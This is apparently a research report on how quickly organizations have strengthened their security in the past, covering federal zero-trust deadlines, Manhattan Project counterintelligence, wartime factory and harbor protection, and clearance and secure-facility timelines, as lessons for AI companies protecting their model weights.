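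The deadline still stood in late 2026. GovCIO Media & Research's *War Department Advances Zero Trust to Meet 2027 Deadline* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the department, reported that officials at a February conference were working toward it but gave no newer percentage. In June, *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) described an AI tool the Army had built to speed up its part of the work. But on November 9, less than 11 months before the deadline, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole department. DISA called such a system "the critical first layer" of its zero-trust design. The department already has ways to identify its users, so the new system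 may replace them rather than fill a gap, but seeking a prototype this late is still a bad sign for the schedule.

Later that month, hackers reportedly broke into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported that the breach could endanger tactical, personnel and logistics data. It is unclear how much of the target level Cloud One had reached, so the breach is weak evidence about whether zero trust works. Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) took it as a sign that zero trust keeps changing, so an organization cannot reach it once and keep it.

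### Flank Speed, which finished early

Flank Speed, a Navy system, met the target almost three years early. It provides email, file storage and office software for unclassified work to more than half a million people. In late 2024, the Defense Department announced that Flank Speed had completed all 91 target-level activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. The result is based partly on testers' attempts to break into the system.

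The Navy had an easier task than most of the Defense Department. It began moving people to Flank Speed in 2021 and built the service on Microsoft's commercial cloud, which came with many of the required functions. Engineers could apply one standard for logins and devices to everyone who joined, instead of adding new checks to hundreds of old applications that each recognized users in their own way. The project did not cover ships' systems, weapons or classified networks.

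Flank Speed is therefore closer to building a new system than to retrofitting an old one, although users still had to be moved into it. About three years passed between the first users and the announcement. An AI company could copy the approach by building a small, strict environment for its model weights and moving only the necessary people and tools into it. One weakness is that a system that relies on a single supplier is exposed to that supplier's failures, and Flank Speed's supplier was Microsoft, the company that lost its signing key.

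### Reasons for the delays

The requirements differ greatly in difficulty, and agencies fell behind on nearly all of them.

| Requirement | Ordered | Due | Progress at last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tier of event logging | August 2021 | August 2023 | 3 of 23 agencies (August 2023) |
| Defense policies for zero trust in weapons | December 2021 | September 2022 | Unfinished in November 2024; new date December 2026 |
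| Civilian zero-trust goals | January 2022 | September 2024 | 87% by officials' count (September 2024) |
| Complete zero-trust plans from Defense components | December 2021 | October 2023 | 7 of 11 in the auditors' sample |
| Secure cloud settings | December 2024 | June 2025 | 24 of 102 agencies (February 2026) |
| Defense target level | October 2022 | September 2027 | 14% of activities (about the end of 2024) |

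Agencies most often blame a lack of money and staff. Officials gave GAO both reasons for their incomplete plans in 2026. Yet a former federal security chief, cited by MeriTalk, estimated that the zero-trust request for fiscal 2024 would total about $12 billion. Part of the trouble was that, in the network-monitoring program, the Department of Homeland Security bought the first set of tools but agencies then had to pay to keep them running. Fifteen of 23 agencies told GAO that these continuing costs were a problem.

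Staff turnover slowed the same program. Twelve agencies complained of turnover at CISA or at the contractors who install the tools, and one said it had to keep teaching new contractors how the agency worked. The military is also short of trained operators. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports a warning from Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs DISA, that giving a military command a complicated zero-trust system without first training its people would fail.

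Old systems are a harder cause of delay to fix, because extra money does not remove them quickly. Sean Connelly, who led zero-trust work at CISA before joining a company that sells zero-trust products, told Federal News Network that some of the systems and data sets that agencies must protect may be decades old. Agencies can be slow to make even small technical changes. GAO's *Secret Service Has Made Progress Toward Zero Trust Architecture, but Work Remains* (2022) recommended that the Secret Service meet a long-standing requirement to move its public-facing systems to a newer internet protocol. By January 2026 the Secret Service had not shown that it had done so, although it had updated its zero-trust plan within two months of GAO's advice.

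Procurement and approval rules add delays before engineers start work. Agencies complained to GAO that software licenses came up for renewal at the wrong point in the budget year. Approvals can take longer than the work. A Marine Corps official told GovCIO Media & Research that engineers used to wait 12 to 18 months for security staff to decide whether their code met the rules. Under a newer system of continuous checks, they get an answer in 15 minutes. If other agencies could do the same, some of the government's slowness would be due to habit and could end quickly.

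It was also often unclear what counted as finished. Air Force leaders trying to meet the 2027 deadline faced "undefined criteria for completion," according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. KPMG's *Move to NIST Rev. 5 now for a more secure government organization* (2025) says there is no definitive test for an acceptable zero-trust design and that agencies regularly shift their deadlines. KPMG sells help with such projects, so it has a reason to stress the difficulties, but the Air Force has no such motive. Vague criteria make delays hard to see and may explain how officials could report being on track so soon before the 14 percent figure.

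Enforcement was also weak. Starks reported that the inspector general concluded CISA lacks the power to make agencies carry out its orders. CISA's 2021 patching order had the same problem. Outside scrutiny is also shrinking, which may make future delays harder to detect. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, cites a finding that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024.

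### Comparing agencies with companies

Governments are often slow, so their record is an imperfect guide to how quickly a rich technology company could raise its security. An AI company does not need Congress to approve its budget, can buy equipment the day it decides to, and can pay a security engineer several times a government salary. Its chief executive can order every team to change its settings within a week and dismiss a manager who refuses. Most of its software is only a few years old. It should therefore avoid most of the delays that come from budget cycles, purchasing rules and decades-old mainframes.

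But the agencies had written orders, published deadlines and outside auditors with the right to check their progress, all of which a company acting on a trigger might lack. They also knew the threat was real, because foreign intelligence services had stolen data from them in 2015 and 2020. A company acting on a test result would have no such theft to point to.

Federal agencies were not clearly slower than companies where the two can be compared directly. In Bitsight's records, agencies fixed the most dangerous known flaws on time more often than other organizations did. Google's and Microsoft's reforms also took years. Both agencies and companies secured logins quickly and old applications slowly.

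Size does not explain the agencies' results either, at least for planning. The Department of Veterans Affairs, the largest civilian department, was one of the five that satisfied GAO, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with fewer than 3,000 staff, was not. A small AI company should therefore not assume that it will be quick just because it is small.

Several of the causes would also apply to such a company. Like the Defense Media Activity, it may not know everything it owns. It probably rents much of its computing from cloud providers, so it could have to wait for a supplier to finish a feature, as two Defense components waited for DISA. And if it commits only to "strong" or "sufficient" security at the trigger, its managers could report steady progress for years, as the Pentagon's did. A company can avoid that last problem with little effort by deciding beforehand which systems the upgrade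 covers, what test each must pass and who outside the security team will run the tests.

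## The Manhattan Project and wartime factory security

Federal agencies could miss their zero-trust deadlines without much consequence, but during the Second World War the American government had far more power to enforce compliance. People who think organizations can raise their security quickly often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an essay on protecting advanced AI, describes Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico, as "built almost overnight." The laboratory opened within a year of the Army taking charge of the project. However, the Army needed most of another year to finish organizing the project's security, and Soviet spies still got through.

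### From voluntary secrecy to an Army division

Scientists started the secrecy themselves in 1939, when refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. American scientists resisted at first, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. The war in Europe changed many minds, and in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most American scientists to hold back sensitive papers.

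Formal rules followed in June 1940, when the uranium program joined the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that sponsored weapons research. The committee required its groups to classify sensitive material, obtain a clearance for every employee and practice strict compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their job required. These rules were two years old when the Army took over in 1942, but the Army still had a great deal to do because a program run from a few laboratories was about to employ tens of thousands of people in new factories and towns across the country.

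| Date | Step | Time since June 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | The Army's Manhattan District starts work and soon forms a small security section | – |
| February 1943 | The district gets its own intelligence section | 8 months |
| Spring 1943 | Los Alamos opens | About 10 months |
| June 1943 | Written rules limit what the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories may tell each other; censors ask the press not to mention atomic energy | 1 year |
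| Late 1943 | Regular censorship of mail at Los Alamos | About 1½ years |
| February 1944 | Security becomes a full division with a larger staff | 20 months |
| January 1945 | The division merges its two military detachments | 31 months |

For its first year and a half, the project borrowed much of its counterintelligence from the rest of the Army. Major John Lansdale, a former lawyer, ran a half-secret group inside Army intelligence that worked for the project under a cover name. The Manhattan District began forming its own counterintelligence corps during 1943. In 1944 the new security division drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's pool of trained investigators and also recruited many civilians. It had eleven branch offices, from New York to Pasadena. Its agents watched suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers.

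AI Frontiers puts the project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000, or about 800 workers for every soldier drawn from that pool. The ratio leaves out the civilians, the site guards and the agents already in place, but it still suggests that the Army could not watch most of the workforce closely.

The project ran into bureaucratic trouble even with wartime authority. Late in 1943 the War Department, to save on investigations at home, ordered Army intelligence to hand its domestic counterintelligence work to another office. The project depended on files about individuals, which regional commands would have taken over. Lansdale asked for an exemption but didn't get one. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, kept its counterintelligence group together by moving it into his own organization.

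### Clearing people who were already at work

Groves judged every security decision, including whom to clear, by his goal of getting the bomb quickly. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled. The project was always short of trained scientists, so its leaders weighed the risk each person posed against their potential contribution.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, had worked on the project since late 1941 with only an interim clearance. Groves appointed him in February 1943, knowing that he had given money to Communist causes and that his wife and brother had been party members. At the end of June, an Army investigator looking into Soviet spying at Berkeley reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party." The investigator listed replacing Oppenheimer as soon as possible as an option, but recommended that Groves warn Oppenheimer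 and assign him two bodyguards who would also watch him. In July, Groves ordered the clearance issued without delay, whatever the file contained, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project."

Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, received full clearance more than a year and a half after he joined the project, and only because Groves, his commander, overruled the investigators. Groves was probably right about him, since no good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer spied. But an AI company that began screening its staff at the trigger would face the same choice with many people at once. It could send its best researchers home until the checks were complete, which would stop the work, or let them keep working before it knew whether it could trust them.

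### Compartmentalization and its price

Under the Army, compartmentalization spread from the laboratories to nearly everything the project did. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers divided factory blueprints so that no one person could see the overall design, and required suppliers to make and assemble equipment in different places. They split orders for raw materials among suppliers to hide what the plants were using. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

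The Manhattan Project set detailed controls on what its laboratories could tell each other. A June 1943 agreement between Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory, which worked on nuclear reactors, listed the subjects the two laboratories could discuss and the people who could discuss them. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a named group leader had to travel to Chicago.

Many scientists hated compartmentalization. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that the policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back." Leo Szilard, another physicist, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept people on the project from realizing that they could make enough light uranium for bombs, and that without it "we could have had it eighteen months earlier." Nobody can test that figure, and Szilard had opposed the policy from the start.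 Groves claimed that the policy made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said that the policy had wasted talent and time. His view is perhaps the most credible because he had disliked the policy and still thought it necessary.

### The Soviet spies

The Manhattan Project's declassified history records more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorized disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance. Investigators found only about a hundred instances of possible espionage, according to the National Counterintelligence Center.

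Counterintelligence agents caught some real spies, usually after information had already leaked. In October 1942, a Communist Party leader on the West Coast advised an employee of the Berkeley laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work there. By February 1943, agents had discovered that information from the laboratory was reaching the Soviet Union. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless posts where it could watch them. A later leak at Berkeley gave Soviet officials details of the reactor process.

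At Chicago, the FBI identified a Soviet agent in April 1944, after he had sent considerable technical information to the consulate in New York. The laboratory dismissed the employees he had been meeting. The Army had since called up one of them, a reserve officer, and posted him to northern Canada. Investigators found that he had taken highly classified papers with him, so they had the papers confiscated from his baggage and had him transferred to the Pacific.

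They missed the most damaging spies, who worked at Los Alamos.

| Spy | Reached Los Alamos | What he passed on | When investigators identified him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist | January 1944 | Information on the plutonium bomb, from late 1944 | About 1950, from decoded Soviet cables; never charged, and not publicly known until the mid-1990s |
| Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theorist on the British team | August 1944 | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb, in 1945 | Confessed in January 1950 |
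| David Greenglass, an Army machinist | August 1944 | Sketches of molds for the explosives that compress the bomb's core, in 1945 | Confessed in June 1950 |

Fuchs spied for longer than the table shows. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945, but he confessed that he began in Britain, before he went to the United States. The Americans relied on his British colleagues' assurances about him. Microsoft made a similar mistake when it trusted the engineer from Affirmed Networks.

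Fuchs and Greenglass arrived six months after security had become a full division, when the fences, mail censors and undercover agents were already in place. This matters for a harden-on-trigger plan because finishing the security program sooner would probably not have stopped them. All of its barriers were meant for people without permission to be there, and both men had permission. Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could learn in a machine shop, but it did much less to limit Fuchs, whose work was close to the center of the bomb's design.

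The people running Manhattan Project security didn't know that it had failed. Their official history expressed the belief that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information," on a page that was released in 2014 and reported on by the Federation of American Scientists. Project investigators first learned of the Los Alamos spying in late summer 1945, after the war, and Fuchs didn't confess until more than four years later. A security team's opinion that nobody has stolen anything is weak evidence, even when the team is large and experienced.

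### Success against Germany and Japan

The project did much better at hiding from its wartime enemies. In early 1944, its leaders reported finding no espionage by Germany, Japan or their allies, although there had been "suspicious indications." They had no confirmed case of enemy sabotage either. When someone drove nails through electric cables at a Tennessee plant, the evidence pointed to disgruntled workers. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon carrying bombs hit a power line and briefly shut down the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, but it had apparently drifted there by chance.

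This record is less impressive than it looks, because Germany may not have tried very hard. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, notes that the German program had foundered by mid-1942 without getting beyond the laboratory. That would have given Germany less reason to spy on the American program, though the Americans learned of the German failure only late in the war.

The Soviet Union was better placed to spy on the project. As an ally receiving American aid, it had a large diplomatic and supply staff in the United States, and its agents could seek help from American Communists and their sympathizers. Many recruits believed they were helping an ally against Germany. The project's success against countries that had few people near the secret should therefore give an AI company little comfort. The Soviet Union is the more relevant opponent because it had contacts inside the laboratories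 before the Army started organizing their security.

### Factories and their guards

Most American war plants made things everyone knew about, such as ships and aircraft, so the main worry there was sabotage. After fighting began in Europe in 1939, the FBI placed at least one agent trained in plant protection in each of its 42 field offices, according to *History of the FBI*. The Army and Navy gave the bureau a list of important plants. Agents surveyed each one and suggested ways to protect it better.

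The FBI's *Quarterly Summary of National Defense Investigations* (1940) reports that by November 15, 1940, the bureau had finished surveys and sent out recommendations for 349 of the 1,178 plants on its list, or about 30 percent. It expected to complete the rest by December 1, but the Army and Navy had already asked for nearly 400 more. The attorney general said in *Checking Sabotage in U.S.*, a newspaper report, that the total had reached 1,200 by early February 1941. Ten months before the United States entered the war, the FBI had thus looked at about as many plants as the original list contained.

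These totals don't show how many owners made the changes their surveys recommended. The surveys also became less thorough, which may explain part of the acceleration. SNAC's *United States. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, an entry in a directory of archives, says that the early surveys were very detailed but that those of 1941 included less about how each plant operated. The Navy took over surveys of its own plants in June 1941, and the Army followed in January 1942, according to the National Archives' *Classification 99*.

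The Army resisted supplying guards. *Preparations for Continental Defense*, a chapter of its official history, describes how Fiorello La Guardia, the director of civilian defense, asked the Army in mid-1941 to raise the 56 military police battalions that its war plans called for. It had three that September. The Army's leaders refused because they expected states and factory owners to stop preparing if the Army offered soldiers. The states had raised forces totaling 108,765 men by the end of October, but most were past draft age and nearly all had full-time jobs.

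After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, regional commanders used whatever troops they could find to protect dams, bridges, factories and other installations across the country. Ten days after the attack, 48,107 soldiers and 13,556 state guardsmen were doing this work. This is one of the fastest large security measures on record. It was possible because the Army already had the men in uniform.

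Using soldiers as guards also badly disrupted other Army work. One commander took 416 men from the training staff of a camp in Virginia, which almost stopped the training of about 9,000 recruits. In southern California, four of the seven available infantry regiments were on guard duty by December 20. General Joseph Stilwell, who commanded them, complained in his journal that everybody wanted protection and "nobody gives a damn if the Army bogs down."

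The Army spent the following months replacing this stopgap. It soon withdrew most combat troops from guard duty outside the Pacific coast, and by mid-February 1942 the number of soldiers on guard had fallen to 31,123. The military police battalions planned in December were ready by May. That summer the Army found a cheaper solution for factories, putting the plants' existing civilian guards under military rules as "auxiliary military police." This force peaked at about 200,000 people in 1943. The Army had an emergency measure within ten days and trained replacements within about five months, but the lasting arrangement took more than a year and relied mostly on the factories' own guards.

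### Harbor guns and minefields

Harbor defenses took much longer because the Army had to build them. In September 1940 it approved a program to install modern guns around major American ports, expecting it to take three years and cost about $82 million. The program included 37 batteries of the largest guns, which could hit a ship 25 miles away. By July 1941, only four of these batteries were ready, and builders had started on five others. When the United States entered the war that December, the ports' fixed defenses had changed little since the program began.

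Declaring war did not speed up the coastal gun program much, because the guns competed for factory space with warships and tanks, which the country needed more. By 1945 the program had cost over $220 million and produced 19 of the largest batteries, about half the planned number. No enemy fleet ever came, and the guns took so long to produce that the danger passed first. This was lucky, since an attack in 1942 would have met mostly old equipment.

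The Army laid mines across many harbor entrances soon after war began, using a type that floated 15 feet below the surface. Friendly ships kept snagging the cables, and in 1943 the Army replaced the mines with ones that sat on the seabed, where ships could pass over them safely.

### The *Normandie* fire

The government took strong powers over ports well before Pearl Harbor. In June 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt invoked the Espionage Act of 1917. Under that act, the officers in charge of major ports had held "near-dictatorial power over shipping" during the First World War, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Long Blue Line*. The Coast Guard grew from 10,064 people in mid-1939 to nearly 24,000 in November 1941, according to *The United States Coast Guard*, a chapter of a Navy history. About 5,200 of the newcomers came from a merger with the agency that ran lighthouses.

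Extra security did not prevent a fire on the *Normandie*, New York's most valuable ship. The French ocean liner had been docked in Manhattan since 1939. The Coast Guard put 110 men aboard in May 1941 and raised the number to 283 in December, when the government seized the ship to carry troops. On February 9, 1942, a worker was cutting down a metal light fixture with a torch when sparks set fire to bales of life preservers nearby. Fire engines pumped so much water into the ship that it rolled over at its pier.

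Many people suspected German agents of starting the fire. The Senate Committee on Naval Affairs' *Investigation of the Fire and Capsizing of the U.S.S. "Lafayette" (Normandie)* (1942) found no evidence of sabotage and blamed carelessness made worse by haste. Two days before the fire, Washington had ordered the ship to leave New York on February 14. The officer in charge of the conversion and the ship's future captain both protested that this was impossible. To meet the deadline, the contractor rushed to hire extra workers, including inexperienced men to watch for fires, but none of these watchers was in the room when the fire started. The only water at hand was in two pails. The ship's direct alarm line to the city fire department had been dead since January 13, when the former French owners stopped paying for it.

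The committee also found that a saboteur could have boarded without much difficulty. About 2,500 civilians were working on the ship that day for the main contractor and 30 subcontractors. The pass system was ineffective, and checks on workers' citizenship and loyalties were slow. Nobody was quite sure which officer was responsible for the ship's security, because the services had skipped the usual written orders when they handed it over. A company that rushes to strengthen its defenses can create similar conditions by bringing in hundreds of contractors when it has little time to check them.

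Sixteen days after the fire, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9074* (1942) made the Navy responsible for protecting ships, harbors and waterfronts throughout the country. The Navy sent the order to its district commanders on March 9 (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, *Protection of vessels, harbors, ports and waterfront facilities*, 1942). But when the senators reported on May 27, more than three months after the fire, New York's waterfront still had no effective system of protection. The Coast Guard had too few people for 700 miles of shoreline and shared authority with customs officials and other agencies. Some labor unions had refused to let their members be fingerprinted until the state legislature passed a law to settle the matter.

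It is hard to say how well any of this protected American industry. According to the National Archives, the FBI opened the vast majority of its sabotage cases between 1939 and 1945 and found deliberate sabotage in almost none of them. Guards may have deterred saboteurs, or there may have been very few saboteurs. In either case, the factories never faced anything like the Soviet effort against Los Alamos.

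### Powers a company lacks

Several of the fastest wartime measures depended on powers that belong to governments.

| Power | Wartime use | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conscription | Drafting dismissed suspects and keeping them under observation; ordering soldiers to guard factories | Dismiss suspects; hire guards |
| Censorship | Reading mail at Los Alamos; asking all editors to avoid words such as "uranium" | Monitor work accounts; require confidentiality agreements |
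| Isolation | Housing scientists and their families in a fenced town | Restrict buildings that staff leave every evening |
| Taking property | Acquiring land at Hanford and moving its residents; seizing the *Normandie* | Buy or rent |
| Secret funding | Hiding the project's cost from most of Congress | Keep some spending from the public, but not from its directors |

Conscription may be the most important wartime power that companies lack. When Berkeley dismissed its suspects, the Army could decide where many of them went next by drafting them. An AI company can dismiss a researcher it distrusts, but the researcher may join a competitor the following week and still remember everything they worked on.

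Press censorship was officially voluntary, but it worked well enough to contain serious slips. In late 1943, Tennessee newspapers quoted an official mentioning secret work on a weapon that might end the war, and a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned an enormous War Department project in Washington State. The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. No AI company could do this today, but it would also have less need to, since everyone knows what it is building.

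Isolation would be difficult for a different reason. The policy researcher Dean Ball, quoted in AI Frontiers, expects that top engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, replies in the same essay that the strictest rules only need to apply to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Even Los Alamos was not fully isolated. Officials censored staff letters rather than banning them, although AI Frontiers writes that staff could not communicate with the outside world at all. Hall and Greenglass both passed on secrets while on leave in New York.

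Limits on outgoing data may catch an insider in the act of stealing a company's model weights, because nobody can memorize them. Groves had no such defense against Fuchs, who could carry the design of the bomb out of Los Alamos in his head, where no guard could find it. The limits also don't protect the ideas behind a model, such as a better training method, because a researcher can easily remember them.

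### Copying a bomb and copying a model

Wartime guards had an easier job because physical attacks leave traces. A wrecked machine stops running and a stolen part is missing from the shelf, but a copied file stays where it was. AI Frontiers points out that copying model weights is trivial for someone with unlimited access to them, and the company may never find out unless it has kept good records. Fences and guards can keep strangers away from the machines, but they cannot stop an employee with a valid login or an intruder working from another continent.

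The consequences of a theft would also arrive sooner for an AI company than they did for the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by mid-1945 but did not test one until August 1949, because its engineers first had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to extract plutonium. The stolen papers could shorten that work but not replace it. A state that stole model weights would need suitable chips and people who knew how to run them, which several states already have, so it might be using the model within days.

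## Classified programs: clearances, secure buildings and insider controls

The wartime Army had to invent much of its atomic security. An American classified program today can use standard measures: people with clearances, companies that the government has approved to hold secrets, and rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. The time needed to put these in place matters to AI companies because RAND's SL5 calls for protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, and the draft standard for SL5 uses the government's rules for secure rooms. A private company could screen its own staff and build its own rooms without the government, probably faster. But it can't grant clearances, and without them its staff can't read most of what intelligence agencies know about the people trying to steal from it.

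### Clearing people

A Top Secret clearance takes three steps: initiation, investigation and adjudication. First, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and the employer submits it. Investigators then check records and interview people who know the applicant. Finally, officials weigh the findings and decide whether to trust the applicant.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for people with clearances, the agency's latest figures show that contractors' employees wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance: 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. Adjudication now takes longer than investigation. The same is true of Secret clearances, where adjudication takes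 117 of the 197 days.

Other official figures give different answers because they cover different people or leave out the slowest cases.

| Who | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors, latest figures | 243 days | Average of all Top Secret cases |
| Defense contractors, late 2025 | 227 days | Fastest 90% of Top Secret cases |
| High-risk positions across government, early 2026 | 148 days | Fastest 90% of cases |
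| Applicants to intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months | Average, with a polygraph test at some agencies |

The 227 days come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and the 9 to 12 months from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a page for job applicants. The government-wide figure is from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). It was 220 days half a year earlier, and the council's goal is 75 days. Much of the improvement is probably because DCSA cut its backlog of investigations from 259,000 to 121,000 over about two years, though the backlog has started to grow again.

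All these numbers are somewhat suspect, because GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness statistics it checked were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Much of what agencies reported to Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was, although officials said they had corrected the method for later data.

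Agencies can get people working sooner by letting them start after a preliminary check of forms, fingerprints and the most revealing records, which takes about 24 days for high-risk positions. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of new workers start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Moving someone who already has a clearance to another part of the Defense Department takes up to two days. An AI company that needed cleared staff quickly would therefore look for people who already have clearances, as many defense contractors do. It could not get clearances for most of its foreign researchers, because normally only US citizens qualify.

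Automation may shorten the wait. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The 243-day average suggests that the whole process has not sped up nearly as much as the checks, perhaps because the human decision takes the longest.

### Approving a company

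A company needs a facility clearance before most of its employees can apply for their own clearances. Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to the company rather than a building. A government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor the company and show that a particular contract requires access to classified information.

According to Morris's slides for contractors (2026), a company has 20 days after DCSA accepts its sponsorship to send its ownership records and other documents, and 45 days to request clearances for its key managers. DCSA also examines whether foreign owners, investors or lenders could influence the company. If they could, the company has to negotiate safeguards, such as government-approved outside directors. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, found in its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026)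 that this review and the negotiations commonly take 40 weeks or more. MITRE relied on contractors and their suppliers, who have an interest in easier rules, but it also asked them for numbers and checked their complaints against written policy.

There is no published official average for the whole facility clearance process. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a recruiter's guide, quotes DCSA as "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck*, by ISI, a firm that sells help with applications, puts the average at 120 to 180 days or more. That looks optimistic for Top Secret work, because if the key managers apply on day 45 and wait the average 243 days, they get their clearances on day 288. A company with foreign investors, as many AI companies have, would spend about as long on the ownership review.

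### Building a secure room

The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705. SAME's *Overview of ICD/ICS 705* (2024), a presentation by a society of military engineers, describes how SCIFs are built. Walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling and may contain plywood, steel mesh or concrete. Builders put bars across air ducts and soundproof the doors. Where an eavesdropper outside might pick up signals from computers, they also line the room with metal foil and filter its power supply.

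The process goes in this order:

1. Officials confirm that the program needs the room and that no existing one will do. NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command, calls this concept approval.
2. A site security manager prepares the security plan and checklists while designers draw the room. Adamo Security's *The 6-Step Process to Integrating the Correct High-Security Features That Guarantee Accreditation*, by a company that builds such rooms, allows four to 24 weeks for design.
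3. A government accrediting official reviews the first set of documents, which can take up to 90 days, according to Adamo Security's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project*.
4. Contractors build the room under the security plan.
5. A government specialist reviews the protection against stray signals. The accrediting official inspects the room, compares it with the documents and grants interim or final accreditation.
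6. Staff move in the classified computers and networks, which need a separate accreditation, sometimes from a different official.

*Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the business-site magazine Area Development, says that SCIF accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months and that rising demand could double this. Design and the first review take four to nine months. Construction and final approval take the rest, but published figures don't separate the two. Contractors find the approval hard to predict. Only 43 percent of respondents to MITRE's questionnaire said that officials had applied the requirements consistently across their last few accreditations.

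Borrowing a room would save most of this time. *ICD 705* says that agencies should be able to use one another's rooms if they meet the standard without waivers, but agencies often insist on their own. The Defense Innovation Board's *Lowering Barriers to Innovation* (2024) reports that transferring a room to a new owner can require rewiring or completely rebuilding it. Commercial landlords could rent out finished rooms, but FAS's *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* explains that the government approves such space for individual customers and contracts, so each new tenant faces another delay.

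### A schedule for 500 people

Suppose an AI company that has never handled classified material wants to move 500 employees into a Top Secret program. It has a sponsor, all 500 are US citizens, and the sponsor lets the company start work on the building immediately. The schedule below uses the times above, plus two assumptions: the slowest clearances take a year, and installing and approving the computers takes three months.

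| Step | Starts | Takes | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Month 0 | 9½ months | Month 9½ |
| Clearance for a typical employee | Month 9½ | 8 months | Month 17½ |
| Clearance for the slowest employees | Month 9½ | 12 months | Month 21½ |
| Secure building | Month 0 | 18 months | Month 18 |
| Classified computers | Month 18 | 3 months | Month 21 |

The program is fully running after about 21½ months. If the company had finished each step before starting the next, it would have needed 42½ months. Construction can run alongside all the paperwork, but employees have to wait for the company's approval and computers have to wait for the room.

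Because the two tracks take about the same time, shortening only one of them barely helps. A company that already had its facility clearance would have all its staff ready by month 12, but they would have to wait until month 21 for a place to work. If it also had an approved building and computers, it would need only the 12 months. If it also hired people who already had clearances, they could start within weeks. The government could probably speed up the clearances, since 500 applicants are less than half a percent of DCSA's backlog, but it has less power to speed up construction.

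The estimate could easily be too low. MITRE mentions a company that can wait more than a year for a connection to the Defense Department's Secret-level network, and a delay like that would push the example past month 30. The estimate also excludes moving the company's own software and data, which took Google and Microsoft years.

### The U-2

Some classified programs have started much faster. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the U-2, a spy plane meant to fly above Soviet air defenses, on November 24, 1954. The plane first flew in early August 1955, a little over eight months later. *The CIA and the U-2 Program* (1998), the CIA's own history by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach, shows that the program was secret from the start and that secrecy did little to slow it.

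Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, ran the project apart from the rest of the agency, with its own offices and message traffic. The CIA paid for the airframes from a reserve that its director could spend without the usual approvals. At Lockheed, the designer Kelly Johnson took engineers from other projects without telling their supervisors why, and put them in a closed part of the factory. Suppliers delivered parts to a front company. When the team needed altimeters that read up to 80,000 feet, far higher than any known airplane could cruise, it told the maker the instruments were for experimental rocket planes.

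In April 1955, the team chose Groom Lake, a dry lake in Nevada, as its test site. It adjoined the government's nuclear test range, which was already closed to the public. Workers had a simple base ready by July. A staffing plan from that April called for 357 people, including those at bases abroad, so the program was somewhat smaller than the 500-person example.

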